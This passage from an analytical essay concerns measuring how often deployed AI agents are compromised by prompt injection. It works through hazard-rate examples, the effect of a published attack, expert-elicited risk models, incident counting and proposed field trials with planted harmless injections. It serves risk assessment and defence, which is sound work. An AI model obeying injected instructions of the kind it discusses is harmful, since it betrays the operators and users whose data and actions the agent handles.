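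The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The gap of 19 cases against 11, out of 40, could be chance. The larger set also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but only by one or two cases. Still, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* sensibly advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques it tested and how the agent held up over hundreds of attempts.

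### Why a measured rate expires

After a test, developers replace models and fix weaknesses, operators connect new tools, and attackers share texts that work. These changes alter the probability of compromise over time. Statisticians call such a process non-stationary, and a constant hazard describes it poorly.

A single round of training can greatly change the hazard. The better search broke 92.5% of the 40 cases on GPT-OSS-20B before PIPETTE training and 10% afterwards. An operator who kept using the first figure would have overestimated the risk about ninefold. Changes can also raise the hazard. He et al. note that they could not detect weaknesses that appear only in the trained version, because they generated their attacks against the original model and trained the agent once.

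Published attacks can raise the hazard much faster than training lowers it. Return to the invented agent that receives five poisoned emails a day:

1. For 20 days, each email has a 0.5% chance of success.
2. The developer improves the model, and for the next 40 days the chance is 0.05%.
3. Somebody publishes an attack that works 10% of the time. The attacker uses it for four days before the developer blocks it.

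The probability that the agent gets through all 64 days without a compromise is

0.995^100 × 0.9995^200 × 0.9^20 ≈ 6.7%

Without the published attack, the chance of avoiding compromise would have been about 54%. Most of the risk came in those four days, and a test on any of the other 60 days would have missed it. An operator in this position would gain more from blocking new attacks quickly than from measuring the everyday rate more precisely. Blocking the attack after two days instead of four would raise the chance of avoiding compromise from 6.7% to about 19%.

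Testers can partly account for updates to an agent by estimating a separate hazard for each version. When an update arrives, they treat the old version's record as censored and start a new one. The estimated hazard for the old version will be too low if the developer issued the update because attacks on that version were starting to succeed.

Exposure changes too. Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. If this forecast is right, an operator who updates the ASR but keeps last year's exposure rate could still badly misjudge the probability of compromise.

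### Estimates from experts

When data are missing, analysts in other fields ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for criminals and states that use AI to attack ordinary computer networks. They modelled nine scenarios, such as ransomware against a small company. In each one, the expected harm per year comes from four factors:

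attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The factors form a Bayesian network, in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it, as in a Bayesian attack graph. A simulation draws every factor from its distribution many times and produces a range of possible harms.

The researchers began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. They based its values on historical attack rates, case studies and reports by police, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks, one with 40 tasks from hacking competitions and one with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured an AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

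Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors in one scenario would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. They gave a confidence interval with each estimate, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked those for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and published them so that other experts could identify points of disagreement.

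None of the nine scenarios involves an agent hijacked by an injection, but the network's structure would fit that case. "Attackers" would be the people who plant injections, and the chance of success would depend on the route through the agent's tools and memory. The network also has a rule for attackers who can try only one of several techniques, for example because they have a single chance to place a text. If two techniques work 30% and 50% of the time and attackers choose them equally often, the chance of success is 40%. The OR rule would give 65%, because it assumes the attacker tries both.

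The inputs would be harder to adapt. Ransomware has a history from which to estimate a baseline, but it is unclear what could replace that history for injected agents. Murray and colleagues also wanted benchmarks that the best systems had not yet mastered, so that scores could still distinguish between them. Off-the-shelf injection tests can't distinguish between well-trained agents, because their attack success rates are all close to zero. Adaptive tests still can, but a score of 10% means something different if the attacker has a better model or a larger budget. The experts would therefore need to know both how resistant the agent is and how capable the attackers' tools are.

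Even a very good injection benchmark might not narrow the final estimate much. Suppose that experts gave these 90% ranges for one company's agent (all invented):

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Success per attempt | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The middle values give 20 × 50 × 0.005 = 5 compromises a year. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the 90% range for compromises is about 860 times the bottom. Learning the success rate exactly would reduce that ratio only to about 670. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers and how often they try, which no laboratory test measures. Experts could still agree that one agent is safer than another, because those two factors might be the same for both.

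### Incidents and insurance claims

Records of real compromises could replace many of these guesses, but the works on exposure do not contain them. Google, Sewani, and Khodayari and colleagues all describe injections that somebody planted. None reports how many deployed agents obeyed one or what losses resulted, and none uses insurance claims. These works therefore cannot show whether a measured ASR of 0.5% means that 0.5% of real exposures lead to compromise, or whether the real rate is ten times higher or lower.

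Incident reports would also miss some compromises. If an assistant copies a contract to a stranger, its user may never find out. An insurance claim shows how much a compromise cost, but only if someone noticed the loss, traced it to the agent and had a policy that covered it. Few claims could mean that agents are secure or that compromises go undetected.

Two incomplete lists of compromises can give a better estimate of the total than either list alone. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer finds 40 compromises in its logs, users report 30, and six appear on both lists. The developer found six of the 30 that users reported, or a fifth. If it found a fifth of all compromises, the total is 40 × 5 = 200. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the two lists are independent. Obvious compromises are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than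 200.

### The data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a forecast that researchers publish and then check. They would measure how often injections succeed against an agent in the laboratory, and follow thousands of deployed copies, recording the outside text each copy received, the version running and the actions that followed. Afterwards they would search the records for injections, using methods that can detect them whether or not the agent obeyed. The forecast number of successful injections would be the number of exposures multiplied by the laboratory rate.

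This would take a large study. If the true attack success rate is 0.5%, researchers need about 4,000 exposures to expect 20 compromises, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.3% to 0.8%. At the exposure rate in the first example, 10,000 agents would take 200 days to produce that many exposures. If only one document in eight million were poisoned, they would take more than 40 years.

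Operators could speed this up by planting harmless injections in material that their own agents will read, such as an instruction to send a meaningless code to an address the operator controls. If each of the 10,000 agents encountered one a month, 4,000 exposures would take 12 days. These trials would test whether the laboratory rate holds for real tasks, real tools and memories built up over months. Researchers would still need the natural exposures to learn how often real attackers reach an agent and how good their injections are.

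Comparing successive injections from the same sender could show whether real attackers improve their texts after a failure. Researchers should report results for targeted accounts separately from results for accounts that encountered an injection by chance, because an average across both groups would not accurately describe either one.

Finally, a developer could assign two versions of an agent to users at random. Both versions would then face roughly the same mix of documents and attackers, even if nobody knew what that mix was. Suppose the first version fails four times as often as the second in the laboratory. If it also fails about four times as often in use, operators can trust the test to choose between versions, even if it doesn't predict the number of compromises. If the two versions fail equally often in use, the test has measured a difference that real attackers do not exploit.
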